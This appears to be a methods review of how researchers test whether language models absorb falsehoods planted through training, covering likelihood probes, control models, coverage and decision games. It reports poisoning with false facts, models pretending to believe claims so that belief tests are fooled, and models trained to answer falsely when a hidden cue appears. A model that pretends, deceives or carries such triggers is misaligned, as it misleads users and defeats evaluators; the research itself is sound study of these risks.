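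There is strong evidence that string probability understates what models can recognise. The evidence that models also have knowledge that no output score captures is weaker and comes mostly from small models. A researcher who has access to log-probabilities but not hidden states probably loses little if the test also includes P(True) or lettered options.

### Asking a model about its own judgements

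The opposite warning, that asking a model can understate what its probabilities contain, goes back to Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They tested six models on English using two methods. The direct method gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The indirect method quotes the same words inside a question about which word is most likely to come next. Both methods read the answer from token probabilities, so the study compares using a model's predictions with asking the model about them. It doesn't compare likelihoods with generated text, although its title might suggest that it does.

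Four experiments tested models on predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing a plausible ending ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"), judging whether one sentence is good English, and choosing the better of two sentences. Reading a model's token probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as asking it, with a few exceptions among both small and large models. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from next-word prediction. When asked, models did better at comparing two sentences than at judging one alone, which fits the idea that ranking is easier than judging.

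Hu and Levy conclude only that a model that fails when asked about a rule of grammar may still have learned the rule. They compare this to the distinction linguists make between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does on a given occasion). They propose that a model's competence lies in its string probabilities and its performance in its responses to prompts.

A follow-up moved from grammar to common sense. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, in *Log probability scores provide a closer match to human plausibility judgments*, used 175 items about social relations. One asks whether "Aalok and Ben are friends" makes more sense after "Aalok likes Ben" or "Aalok hates Ben". Across five models, these were the results:

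| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the sentence after each context | 72–83% |
| Choosing context 1 or 2 | 49–53% |
| Rating each combination from 1 to 5 | 50–64% |

People gave matching answers in the two question formats 96% of the time, and the models did so between 54% and 83% of the time. But one of the models, MPT-7B, chose context 1 in 346 of 350 cases. Like the run of 1,200 "YES" answers, this is a strong preference for one label, so it is weak evidence about whether the model can tell friends from enemies.

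For questions of fact, later work has largely reversed the earlier result and found that asking the model works better than measuring the probability of text. In Inside-Out, P(True), a method in which the model is asked about an answer, beat string probability in every setting. Armstrong and colleagues got better results in most of their tests when the model chose between lettered options than when they scored the answer text. Bondielli and colleagues found that large models choose the truth more often when asked than when scored on bare statements. The models in the two earlier studies were also weaker than today's and had no worked examples to follow. When Villuri and colleagues gave their smallest model four examples, its accuracy rose from 50% to 81%, mainly because the examples moved the cut-off.

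A wrong answer to a question doesn't prove that a model lacks a fact, and neither does a low probability for a string that states the fact.

### Recognition comes first and lasts longer

Inside-Out examined finished models. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) studied how the gap develops by teaching 150 invented facts to eight open-weight models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. One was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded training sentences. After every pass through the training text, the researchers asked the models to supply the answer, to confirm the right answer and to reject a wrong one.

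All eight models learned to verify facts before they learned to produce them. At times during training, verification was well above chance while production was still near zero. A gap in raw accuracy alone would be weak evidence of this, because guessing gets 50% on the verification questions and almost nothing on the open ones. The gap between verification and production closed with more training in most models, but it persisted throughout in the smallest Phi-4 model.

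The researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the original facts fell sharply, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and stabilised at a higher level, especially in larger models.

Davidson and colleagues graded written answers. The models reasoned before they replied, and another model judged the result, so none of these curves shows token probabilities. Some of the early gap may therefore come from grading, because the probability of "Hoibalbali" could have been rising before the model first wrote it. During the training on unrelated facts, the researchers also tracked the loss on the original sentences (their average negative log-probability per token). This loss rose as production collapsed, while verification held up. A likelihood probe would probably have followed production here, and shown the facts fading while the models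 could still recognise them.

The gap also appears in commercial models. GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting got 50% right when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score to verify, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. More reasoning didn't meaningfully improve how often it produced the right score or how well it verified scores overall.

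### Accepting the old answer and the new one

In the third phase, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and trained the models further. The models then wrote the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked, they often confirmed both, which the researchers call a multi-verse state. The new text did not state that the old answer was wrong.

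A model that accepts both the old answer and the new one isn't always contradicting itself. A disease can have two cures, so confirming both may be consistent, but a country usually has one capital, so confirming two would be a contradiction.

A test on pop charts avoids this problem, because only one song can hold a given rank in a given week. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models had to reject false statements about which song held a given rank in the Billboard Hot 100. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same rank in a nearby week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The difference was largest for songs one week away and faded by five weeks. The models may retain traces of older answers, or they may have trouble with dates.

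The finding means that a right answer is weak evidence that a falsehood has been fully corrected. Suppose a developer discovers that a model gives Sydney as Australia's capital and trains it on true statements until it writes "Canberra". The greedy answer is now right and the margin is positive, but a user who has read that Sydney is the capital and asks the model to confirm it may still get a "yes". People who have already encountered a falsehood are probably the most likely to ask for confirmation of it.

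Neither the margin nor the paired true-or-false questions that Tian and Rizoiu use can distinguish a model that accepts both cities equally from one that rejects both equally. Both models score 0.5 on the paired questions, so the researcher has to report P(True) for each city separately.

A general tendency to say yes could then be mistaken for acceptance of the old falsehood. The chart experiment suggests also testing a city, such as Melbourne, that the training text never called the capital. If the corrected model accepts Sydney much more often than Melbourne, and a matched control does not, the false training still affects its answers.

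Training text meant to correct a falsehood could also deny it, with sentences such as "Sydney is not the capital of Australia". Davidson and colleagues trained only on the new answers, so they did not test whether explicit denials would make a model reject the old answer.

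## Checking a probe against controls and known cases

When a likelihood margin falls after a model has trained on false statements, the falsehood is only one possible cause. Any further training changes a model's probabilities and can make the model worse at following a question format, or more likely to mention a city whatever the question. Researchers can separate these causes by running the same test on cases where they already know what the result should be, such as a model that was not trained on the falsehood or one that is only pretending to believe it.

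### Controls trained on true statements

The most useful known case is a matched control model. Tian and Rizoiu train it on the same number of sentences as the falsely trained model, in the same positions and from the same templates, and change only the city named. Both models also have the same training schedule and random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training).

Comparing the falsely trained model with the original one instead can be badly misleading. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about capitals or about the spleen, in true and false versions, then gave it the MMLU questions:

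| Topic of the documents | Original model | After truthful training | After false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77.4% | 73.3% | 73.0% |
| Spleen | 77.4% | 69.6% | 69.3% |

Accuracy fell 8 points below the original model's after training on the false spleen documents and 7.8 points after training on the truthful ones, so the false content seems to explain little of the drop. Comparing only with the original model can also obscure a difference. With five worked examples in the prompt, the original scored 72.07% and the model trained on false capitals scored 72.08%, but the truthful control scored 73.24%.

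Truthful training can even break a task completely. Tian and Rizoiu asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B which of two groups of cities, A or B, contained a country's capital. The truthful controls had answered all 12 direct questions about capitals correctly, yet many of their replies to this task were invalid:

| Invalid replies out of 768 | Original model | After truthful training | After false training |
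|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 768 | 648 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 271 | 0 |

The invalid replies from the truthful controls repeated background text, a sign that the models had overfitted to a small set of documents. Without the control, Llama's 648 failures would have looked like damage from the falsehood. Comparing the likelihoods of the letters A and B would have hidden all of these failures.

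A close reading of the control results in Churina and colleagues' study suggests that, for 3-billion-parameter models, most of the damage to commonsense reasoning came from the extra training. The control, trained on unpoisoned text, started at 0.529 on the HellaSwag benchmark and fell by 0.15 to 0.17 in its later checkpoints. The models trained on false text fell by 0.12 to 0.16 on average, and by no more than 0.18 at their worst checkpoint. The paper nevertheless reports that false text severely damaged commonsense reasoning and that the control declined much less. The 7-billion-parameter models fell by more, 0.21 to 0.27, but the published control experiment doesn't cover that size.

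The control model must also have learned the facts being tested. In a study of correction, Tian and Rizoiu required clean models to favour the truth in at least 90% of factual comparisons and to get 80% of choices right in a guessing game before any false training began. Six of nine combinations of model and type of fact failed the game requirement and were dropped. The same rule makes sense for a likelihood probe. If a model never learned the atomic number of gold, a negative margin after false training is poor evidence that it learned a false one.

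### How much two clean models differ

Two models trained on the same true text with different seeds will still disagree on some questions. To measure this, Tian and Rizoiu train a second clean model, B, on the same text as the first, A, but with a different seed. They then compare both with the falsely trained model, P, in the guessing game, where a fixed rule turns a model's yes-or-no answers into a choice among eight cities.

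Let *T*(X, Y) be the share of rounds in which model X's answers lead to the true capital and model Y's answers lead to the false one. The excess transition rate is

$$T_{\text{excess}}=T(A,P)-\tfrac12\left[T(A,B)+T(B,A)\right]$$

The first term is the share of rounds that change from true to false between the clean model, A, and the falsely trained one, P. The second term subtracts the share that change in the same way between two clean models, A and B, averaged over both directions because neither comes before the other. Suppose the share is 11% from A to P, 2% from A to B, and 3% from B to A. The excess is then 11 − 2.5 = 8.5 percentage points.

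With 1,000 false sentences per country, the excess was 8.9 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 3.1 points for the 1.5-billion one. With clean model B as the reference instead of A, it was 11.2 and 2.7 points. The excess was positive in all 12 combinations of model, dose and training run with either reference. But for the smaller model at this dose, the difference between the two estimates had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across three runs, so one pair of clean models gives only a rough idea of how much clean models differ.

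The same comparison works for margins. If false training lowers a margin by 0.5 nats and the two clean models differ by 0.4 nats, the fall could easily be due to the seed.

### Matching words and topics

The false answer may appear less often in a truthful control's training data than in the falsely trained model's. If false training adds 500 sentences containing "Sydney", the word may become more probable in every context, whether or not the model associates it with the capital of Australia.

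Tian and Rizoiu solved this in one experiment by rotating the capitals among 12 countries. Each false capital was another country's true one, so every city appeared equally often in the true and false texts. In the spleen documents, "left" and "right" each appeared 1,979 times in both versions.

The control should also cover the same topic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models finetuned on narrow data, 20 of them on synthetic documents that stated false facts. The researchers compared each model's internal activations with the original model's on the first five tokens of random web text. Even on this text, the average difference usually revealed the training topic. For a model trained on false baking advice, it pointed to words such as "Culinary". When the researchers added the difference to that model's activations and asked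 for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about baking a cake.

A model trained on cake documents may give a higher probability to anything that sounds like a recipe, including "450 °F". A control trained on true cake documents should have much the same bias, which the original model lacks. Mixing ordinary web text into the training data removed most of the trace left by training, but sometimes made the model learn the intended content less well.

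Another safeguard is to include questions about facts that the training did not target. After training on a false claim about the spleen's position, the models favoured the false answer on all 12 questions about its position and still favoured the true answer on three questions about its function. But on two of five other questions that the training should not have affected, at least one of the trained models favoured a wrong answer. A single reversed answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has absorbed a falsehood.

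### A model that is only pretending

The clearest known false positive is the honey experiment described earlier. The researcher trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents claiming that honey spoils quickly, and the model scored between about 50% and 80% on the four question formats. The researcher then tried prompts on the model without this training. Stating the claim in the system prompt worked poorly on every format except the easiest. Adding ten examples of answers that went along with absurd claims, such as that Alexis de Tocqueville was the first US president, produced higher scores than the training did. The direct instruction to pretend produced perfect scores, which barely changed when the prompt also warned the model that it had been trained on something false, or stated the true fact.

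One objection is that these tests weren't designed for models told to pretend. A pregnancy test is still good when used as intended, even though someone can fool it by adding hormones to the sample. The researcher accepts this for anyone who asks an ordinary model plain questions, but sees a problem when people use the tests to develop better ways of implanting beliefs. If a training method works by teaching the model to pretend it holds a belief, the method will score well and its developers will keep it. This could happen even without an instruction to pretend, because models sometimes treat an implausible claim stated as fact as a cue for role-play.

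The reply is convincing, because a test that gives belief and pretence the same score can't help anyone choose between a method that produces belief and one that produces pretence.

The researcher then looked for a question that a pretending model would refuse to play along with. The new claim was that bleach is a good sports drink, and the questions came from imaginary users about to drink some. The pretending model endorsed the claim most often of any version, but only about 20% of the time, and the trained model did so less. The researcher's main guess was that the model hadn't been trained enough on the claim, so the experiment doesn't settle whether harmful questions can separate belief from pretence.

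#### Would likelihoods do better?

The honey experiment tested only generated answers. Likelihood probes would probably fail in the same way if the instruction to pretend stayed in the prompt. An answer's likelihood depends on the text before it, and a model that reliably writes a false answer after that text must be assigning that answer a high probability. P(True) would probably fail as well, since the instruction applied to every question.

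Removing the instruction would restore the original margin exactly, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. But it would also restore the model's written answers, so likelihoods have no advantage over them here.

Pretence learned in training is harder to detect, because there is no instruction to remove. Likelihood probes may be especially vulnerable, because training on documents directly raises the probability of the sentences in them, even if the model would never rely on their content.

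In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) instructed models to give false answers about ethical dilemmas, then showed each answer to the same model in a fresh conversation without the instruction. Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B rated at least 97% of the answers "almost certainly incorrect", the lowest category. They also tested models that others had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant cue, such as a female name. When the cue was present, two of these models rated their false answers as 84% and 87% likely to be true on average.

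Asad and colleagues suggest that these two models behave as though they believe their false answers. But the cue was still in the prompt when the models gave their ratings, and a trained habit of answering falsely could extend to the rating. Asking again without the cue would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Paraphrases, formats and languages

An absorbed falsehood should still appear when the question changes its form. Churina and colleagues wrote each question in ten formats and print the results for one example, which asks for the rubber object that hockey players hit back and forth. The true answer is "puck" and the planted one "ball". These are half of the formats:

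| Format | Answer before false training | Answer at the first checkpoint with a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Puck | Ball |
| Sentence to complete | Puck | A small, hard disc that slides on ice |
| Yes or no: is it a puck? | No | A rambling post that calls it a ball |
| Multiple choice | Hockey stick | The disc |
| Structured data (JSON) | "The answer is 42." | A remark that names no object |

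Across the ten formats, the later model named a ball in five, described or named a disc in four and gave no answer in one. This example is more mixed than Churina and colleagues' overall conclusion that the shifts persist across formats. The model also got three of the ten wrong before any training on false information, so a researcher needs a separate baseline for each format.

The example is also weak because its "false" answer is sometimes true. Street hockey players use a ball, and some of the training text was about street hockey. A model that answers "ball" may have learned which kind of hockey its text discusses.

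No single prompt format draws the most false answers from every model. In a test that swapped the capitals of 12 countries, Llama gave 11 false answers when Tian and Rizoiu asked for a sentence and six when they asked for a city. Qwen2.5 1.5B gave none when asked for a sentence and 11 when asked for a city. A researcher who used only one of these prompts could have concluded that either model had absorbed more of the falsehood, depending on the prompt.

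To test whether the change carried over to another language, Churina and colleagues had a trained native speaker translate the questions into Russian. The share of correct answers fell in both languages as training went on. In English the models increasingly gave the planted answer, while in Russian more of their answers matched neither the true answer nor the planted one. The falsehood may have transferred only weakly to Russian, but training on English text may also have made the models worse at Russian. Russian scores from a model trained on true English statements would help distinguish these explanations.

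The change in a likelihood margin is also safer to compare across languages than the margin itself. The test wordings should not appear in the training text, so that the probe measures more than how well the model has memorised particular sentences.

### Coverage

A margin doesn't reflect how likely the model is to write either answer, so researchers also need to check coverage, the total probability of the answers that the probe compares:

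$$C=P(a^{+}\mid x)+P(a^{-}\mid x)$$

In the Australian example, coverage after false training is 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.95, so the two cities account for nearly all the probability the model assigns to what comes next. The same margin could occur with coverage below 1%.

Asad and colleagues ran into this problem with P(True). They add up the probabilities of "True", "Yes" and their spelling variants to get *p*_T, do the same for "False" and "No" to get *p*_F, and calculate

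$$P(\text{True})=\frac{p_T}{p_T+p_F}$$

Dividing *p*_T by *p*_T + *p*_F corrects for any probability that the model gives to opening words, but it also hides the size of that sum, called the coverage. The result is 0.75 whether *p*_T and *p*_F are 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.00006 and 0.00002.

The researchers left GPT-OSS-20B out of this part of the study because the words "True" and "False" had no usable probability at the position they measured. They attribute this to the model's chat template, the fixed layout that a program wraps around each message. The model probably gives most of the probability at that position to a formatting marker that comes before the answer. If so, adding the marker to the prompt and measuring at the next position might fix the problem.

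A score with good coverage can still be unreliable, so it is worth testing it on answers already known to be honest or deceptive. When Qwen3-32B had been instructed to answer falsely, its P(True) for those answers averaged between 0.003 and 0.019, depending on the wording of the instruction. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the average was between 0.57 and 0.61, which would count most of the false answers as true. On a second benchmark, GLM's P(True) averaged 0.93 for honest answers and 0.89 for deceptive ones, although its ratings in words separated them much better, at 0.81 and 0.56. Asad and colleagues conclude that P(True) is unreliable for this model.

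There is no natural cut-off for acceptable coverage. Researchers should report coverage for both the control and the falsely trained model, because a change in coverage can show that training has altered how the model begins its answers.

### Agreement between graders

Likelihood scores need no grader, but researchers usually check them against written answers that have to be graded. Tian and Rizoiu had two people label 660 generated answers about capitals without knowing which model had written them. The labels were truth, planted falsehood, conflicting claims, abstention, other answer and invalid response. The labelers agreed on 656 answers, for a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.988. All four disagreements were about whether a reply was an invalid response or belonged under "other answer".

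Agreement this high is possible because a city's name is easy to recognise. The same study had two people label 240 generated accounts of the Australian bushfires, with less consistent results:

| Question for the labellers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the account say that people were arrested for arson? | 240 of 240 | 1.00 |
| Does it overstate anyone's legal status? | 218 of 240 | 0.56 |
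| Does it respond to the prompt? | 126 of 240 | 0.12 |

Agreement on legal status was 91%, but the kappa implies that about 79% would be expected by chance. Tian and Rizoiu use the legal-status labels only to illustrate individual cases, and they don't filter any results by the responsiveness labels. Even perfect agreement would show only that two people apply a label in the same way. They could both be wrong, and they can sometimes tell from an answer's content which kind of training produced it.

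A model used as a judge needs the same check. Asad and colleagues used GPT-5-Nano to judge whether replies were deceptive. After they removed the replies that people found unclear, GPT-5-Nano flagged 89% of the replies that people had called deceptive, and people agreed with 94% of its flags. On another 600 replies, however, it agreed with three other model judges only 70% to 82% of the time. Deception is harder to judge than the name of a capital, so good agreement on one kind of label doesn't guarantee good agreement on another.

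### How many independent results there are

A study can contain thousands of scores and still have few independent results. In their comparison of clean and falsely trained models, Tian and Rizoiu played 25 rounds of the guessing game for each of 11 countries in each of three training runs, 825 rounds in all. The 25 rounds for one country depend on the same learned fact, so they tend to go right or wrong together. If *n* is the total number of rounds, *k* the number per country and run, and ρ the correlation between rounds in the same group, the effective sample size is roughly

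$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If rounds for the same country in the same run have a correlation of 0.5, the 825 rounds provide about as much information as 63 independent ones. If the correlation is 1, they provide as much as 33, one for each country in each run. The same calculation applies to a likelihood probe with 25 paraphrases of each question.

Tian and Rizoiu therefore treat rounds as repeated measurements. To estimate uncertainty, they draw countries at random, with repeats allowed, and keep all the results for each one. They do this 10,000 times and look at how much the estimate varies. The three runs contain only 28 different countries, because some appear in more than one run.

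Pairing the facts also helps. Asad and colleagues compare two answers to the same question before averaging over questions. If one fact's margin falls from 18 nats to 15 and another's from 4 to 1, both fall by 3 nats, even though the margins themselves are very different.

None of this accounts for chance differences between training runs. In the first run with documents about capitals, false training lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.31 points compared with the truthful control, with a 95% interval from −0.86 to +0.24 based on 14,042 questions. Tian and Rizoiu repeated the experiment twice with the same text and new seeds. One repeat showed a loss of 0.35 points and the other a gain of 10.45 points, far outside the interval. That gain appeared because the truthful control in that run scored unusually low, at 61.1%, not because the false text improved the model.

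Asad and colleagues trained one of their models three times and got nearly identical results, so seeds don't always matter this much, but finding out requires repeated runs. With only three runs, listing every result is more informative than giving an average and an interval.

### The checks applied to Canberra and Sydney

In the running example, training on false text lowered Canberra's margin over Sydney from 3.11 to 0.32 nats. To find out why, the researcher trains clean models A and B with different seeds. Their training text names Canberra as the capital and mentions Sydney as often as the false text does, but in true sentences such as "Sydney is the largest city in Australia". All the numbers here are invented.

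| Margin, in nats | Clean A | Clean B | False training | Fall from A | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is" | 2.92 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 2.60 | 0.24 |
| Average of five new wordings | 2.70 | 2.85 | 0.60 | 2.10 | 0.15 |
| Lettered options, both orders averaged | 3.40 | 3.10 | 2.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| The question in Russian | 1.90 | 2.30 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Capital of New Zealand: Wellington over Sydney | 4.80 | 4.60 | 4.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

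The fall on the original prompt is about 11 times the gap between the clean models, and most of it remains when the prompt is reworded. The falls with lettered options and in Russian are less than twice the gap, so they are much weaker evidence. Sydney also became more likely relative to Wellington, although the training text never mentioned New Zealand. About 0.6 of the 2.6 nats may therefore reflect a general tendency to name Sydney as a capital, which leaves roughly 2 nats specific to Australia.

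Coverage on the original prompt is 0.98 for both clean models and 0.95 after false training, so low coverage can't explain the fall. The prompts contain no instruction to pretend, but the margins can't rule out that the model learned to pretend during training. The researcher also samples 100 answers from each model, and two people label them without knowing which model wrote each one. The labellers need a rule for replies that mention both cities, such as "Sydney is the largest city, but the capital is Canberra".

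These results cover only one fact in one training run. Repeating the run with two new seeds might give falls of 1.4 and 3.3 nats on the original prompt, which would confirm the direction of the effect but leave its size uncertain. To test whether the effect extends to other facts, the researcher would have to plant false capitals for other countries too, since more paraphrases about Australia would only test the same fact.

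## Whether a probe predicts how the model uses a false belief

A likelihood probe can pass every control and still poorly predict how a model uses a falsehood. Suppose training on false information has made a model favour Sydney as Australia's capital. A user may never ask for the capital, but may ask for help planning a visit to the Australian parliament. Predicting which city the model will put in the plan is the hardest test of a probe, because the probe and the planning request have little in common beyond the fact they both depend on.

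Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, set two conditions for a reported belief to explain a model's decisions. The belief should guide decisions, so that they change when it does. It should also be complete, so that the decision reveals nothing more about the truth to someone who already knows the reported belief. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the diagnosis carried some information about the patient that the stated probability did not. Using this information reduced prediction error by an average of only about 5% or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The study tested stated probabilities, but a token-likelihood margin should meet the same conditions if it is used to represent a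 belief.

### A decision built from one fact

Tian and Rizoiu carried out the most direct test on planted falsehoods, with a game called Guess the Capital. It works like this:

1. They train one model on false statements about capitals and a matched control on true ones. Neither text mentions the game.
2. They lay out eight city cards: a country's true capital, the planted false one and six others.
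3. Each card has a code of seven yes-or-no answers. Each question asks whether the capital is one of four cities, namely those with "yes" at that place in their codes.
4. The model answers the seven questions from memory, without seeing the full board.
5. A fixed rule, with nothing learned in it, picks the card whose code has the fewest mismatches with the model's answers. If cards tie, it picks the one that best fits the model's confidence in each answer.

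Any two codes differ in exactly four places. Here is one possible set for three of the eight cards:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Madrid | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Only questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 have different answers for Paris and Berlin. If the model gives Berlin's answer to just one of them, the rule still picks Paris, and if it does so on three, the rule picks Berlin. If it gives Berlin's answer only on questions 1 and 2, Paris, Berlin and Madrid tie with two mismatches each, and a further error on question 4 makes Madrid the outright winner. When the model has only partly absorbed the falsehood, the rule can therefore pick a city that the false text never called the capital.

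### Near-total success on the probe, small changes in the game

Tian and Rizoiu played 25 boards per country with eight models, each trained five times on 1,000 false sentences per country. The direct probe compared the likelihoods of the true and false capitals after simple openings.

| Model | Probe favours false capital | False card picked, control → false training | True card picked, control → false training |
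|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

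The probe favoured the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases, while false picks rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the controls. In the extreme case, Qwen3.5 9B, the probe almost always favoured the false capital, yet the model's answers still led to the true capital on 96.1% of boards.

The game also takes its answers from likelihoods. For each question, the program compares the probabilities of "true" and "false", with the correction for a constant preference described earlier, and the model generates no text. The gap is therefore between two uses of the same fact, completing a sentence about the capital and judging whether the capital is in a group, rather than between likelihoods and behaviour. Davidson and colleagues found a similar split between producing a fact and verifying it.

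The probe's pass-or-fail scoring also explains part of the gap, since the false capital's average share in parallel runs of the smallest model was only 61%. On single questions that separated the two capitals, that model took the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models. These scales aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between 61% and 42% is much smaller than the gap between 100% and 21%.

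The fixed rule accounts for much of the remaining drop. If each of the four separating answers independently has a probability *q* of following the false capital, the chance that at least three do so is

$$4q^3(1-q)+q^4$$

The formula gives 21% for *q* = 0.424 and 7% for *q* = 0.277, almost exactly the rates at which the false-trained model and its control picked the false card. The match is partly luck, since the formula ignores ties and mistakes on the other three questions. But it suggests that a falsehood can influence many answers but rarely decide the outcome of a task that needs several of them to agree.

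Other errors are harder to interpret. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, while its false picks rose by only 10.3. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy dropped on questions that separated the true capital from the false one and rose slightly on the others, as we would expect if the falsehood caused the errors. In a separate run of Gemma with fewer false sentences, accuracy fell by similar amounts on both kinds of question. Much of Gemma's loss may therefore come from a general decline in its ability to do the task.

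### Facts that pass the probe

A correct probe result did not guarantee that false training had left a model's decisions unaffected. After training on 500 false sentences per country, the two smallest Qwen models each still favoured the true capital on the probe in 15 of 33 cases. Tian and Rizoiu counted the boards on which the clean model's answers led to the true capital and the false-trained model's answers led to the false one.

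| | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Boards that changed from true to false | 63 | 18 |
| Of these, boards for facts that passed the probe | 26 | 12 |
| Same change between two clean models, passing facts only | 3 | 1.5 |

Passing facts made up 45% of all the facts, and they account for 41% of the changed boards in one model and 67% in the other. A researcher could have guessed which countries would go wrong in the game about as well without the pass-or-fail result.

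The size of the margin might predict decisions better than a pass does, since the facts that passed had lost nearly all of their margin. Tian and Rizoiu checked whether countries with a larger shift towards the false capital also had more changed picks. The rank correlations ranged from −0.63 to +0.77 across models, doses and runs. Each correlation used only 11 countries, so it would have to reach about 0.6 to rule out chance. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 four times out of five would take about 29 countries. The study therefore leaves open whether margins predict decisions.

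### Decisions that the model writes

Tian and Rizoiu tested decisions in generated text by having two models write A or B to indicate which group contained the capital. The results for Llama 3.1 8B provided almost no usable evidence, because after training on false information its few valid replies were all "B".

Gemma 2 9B wrote a valid letter every time. When asked directly for a capital, it gave the false one for all 12 countries. But when the true and false capitals were in different groups, it chose the true capital's group on 64 of 96 prompts. When both were in the same group, so the falsehood couldn't change the answer, it chose correctly on 70 of 96. The falsehood seems to have changed few of its decisions, and here the gap between stating the falsehood and using it appears in written text as well as in likelihoods. The comparison with truthful training is weak, though, because many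 of the control's replies were invalid.

A model is more likely to use a falsehood in a decision if it writes the falsehood down first. In the currency questions described earlier, models mostly went wrong when they had to name the capital first. Tian and Rizoiu then kept only the prompts where the truthful control answered correctly with and without naming the capital first, and where the false-trained model knew the false capital's currency. Only four of 348 prompts met these conditions, three about Chile and one about France. On all four, the false-trained model gave the right currency when asked for it alone and the false capital's currency after naming that capital. This shows that a false belief can lead to a false answer, but four prompts are too few to estimate how often it does.

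### Correct answers and a broken game

The probe and game results differed most after correction. In one study, false statements replaced the true ones instead of appearing beside them, and the researchers then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the truth. The model passed the probe, favouring the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. In the game, however, its answers led to the true card on 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from picking at random. Clean models with the same further training reached 88.4%.

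Tian and Rizoiu correctly conclude that correction restored the fact but not the decisions built on it. This doesn't mean the model still believed the falsehood, since it chose the false card on only 25 of 825 boards. It answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct, and it did badly even on questions where the true and false capitals were in the same group. Before the correction, it had picked the true capital on 81% to 94% of boards. Together, the false training and the correction seem to have damaged its ability to answer this kind of question. A probe that found no false belief would be accurate, but a poor guide to whether the model was fit for use.

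The result comes from three runs of one small model. In similar tests with other models or facts, clean models also lost the ability to play the game after correction, or had never played it well enough to be included.

### A story that outlives its number

Real-world falsehoods usually have several parts, and a model can retain some of them without the others. The Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires combined a false number (183 instead of 24) with a false story of arson arrests. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from these posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. They trained other copies of the model on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text.

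Models trained on the false posts asserted in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Ten of the 12 prompts did not mention arson, and 13 of the 15 assertions came in response to those ten. The count varied across the three training runs (5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers), but neither control exceeded 1 of 12 in any run.

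Only seven of the 15 assertions gave the number 183. One of the others reported 13 arrests for arson, a number that wasn't in the claim. Searching for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

To find out which part of the posts taught the story, the researchers rewrote them in four versions, with three runs of four questions for each:

| Number in the text | Wording in the text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
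|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The model learned the story from the wording and the number from the number itself, almost independently. A likelihood probe that compared "183" with "24" would measure only whether the model had learned the number. This limitation comes from the choice of answers, since a researcher could just as easily use likelihoods to compare "arrested for arson" with "charged".

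Decisions based on the number also stayed wrong after the models had mostly stopped giving it. Late in training on the original posts, the models gave 183 in 3 of 48 replies, down from 22. The researchers applied two rules to each reply, checking whether the reported count of charges was above 50 and whether it was above 100. Wrong outcomes rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Many replies had only moved from 183 to 133, which is still above both limits. But wrong outcomes also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68, so part of the increase was unrelated to the false posts.

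### How deep an implanted belief goes

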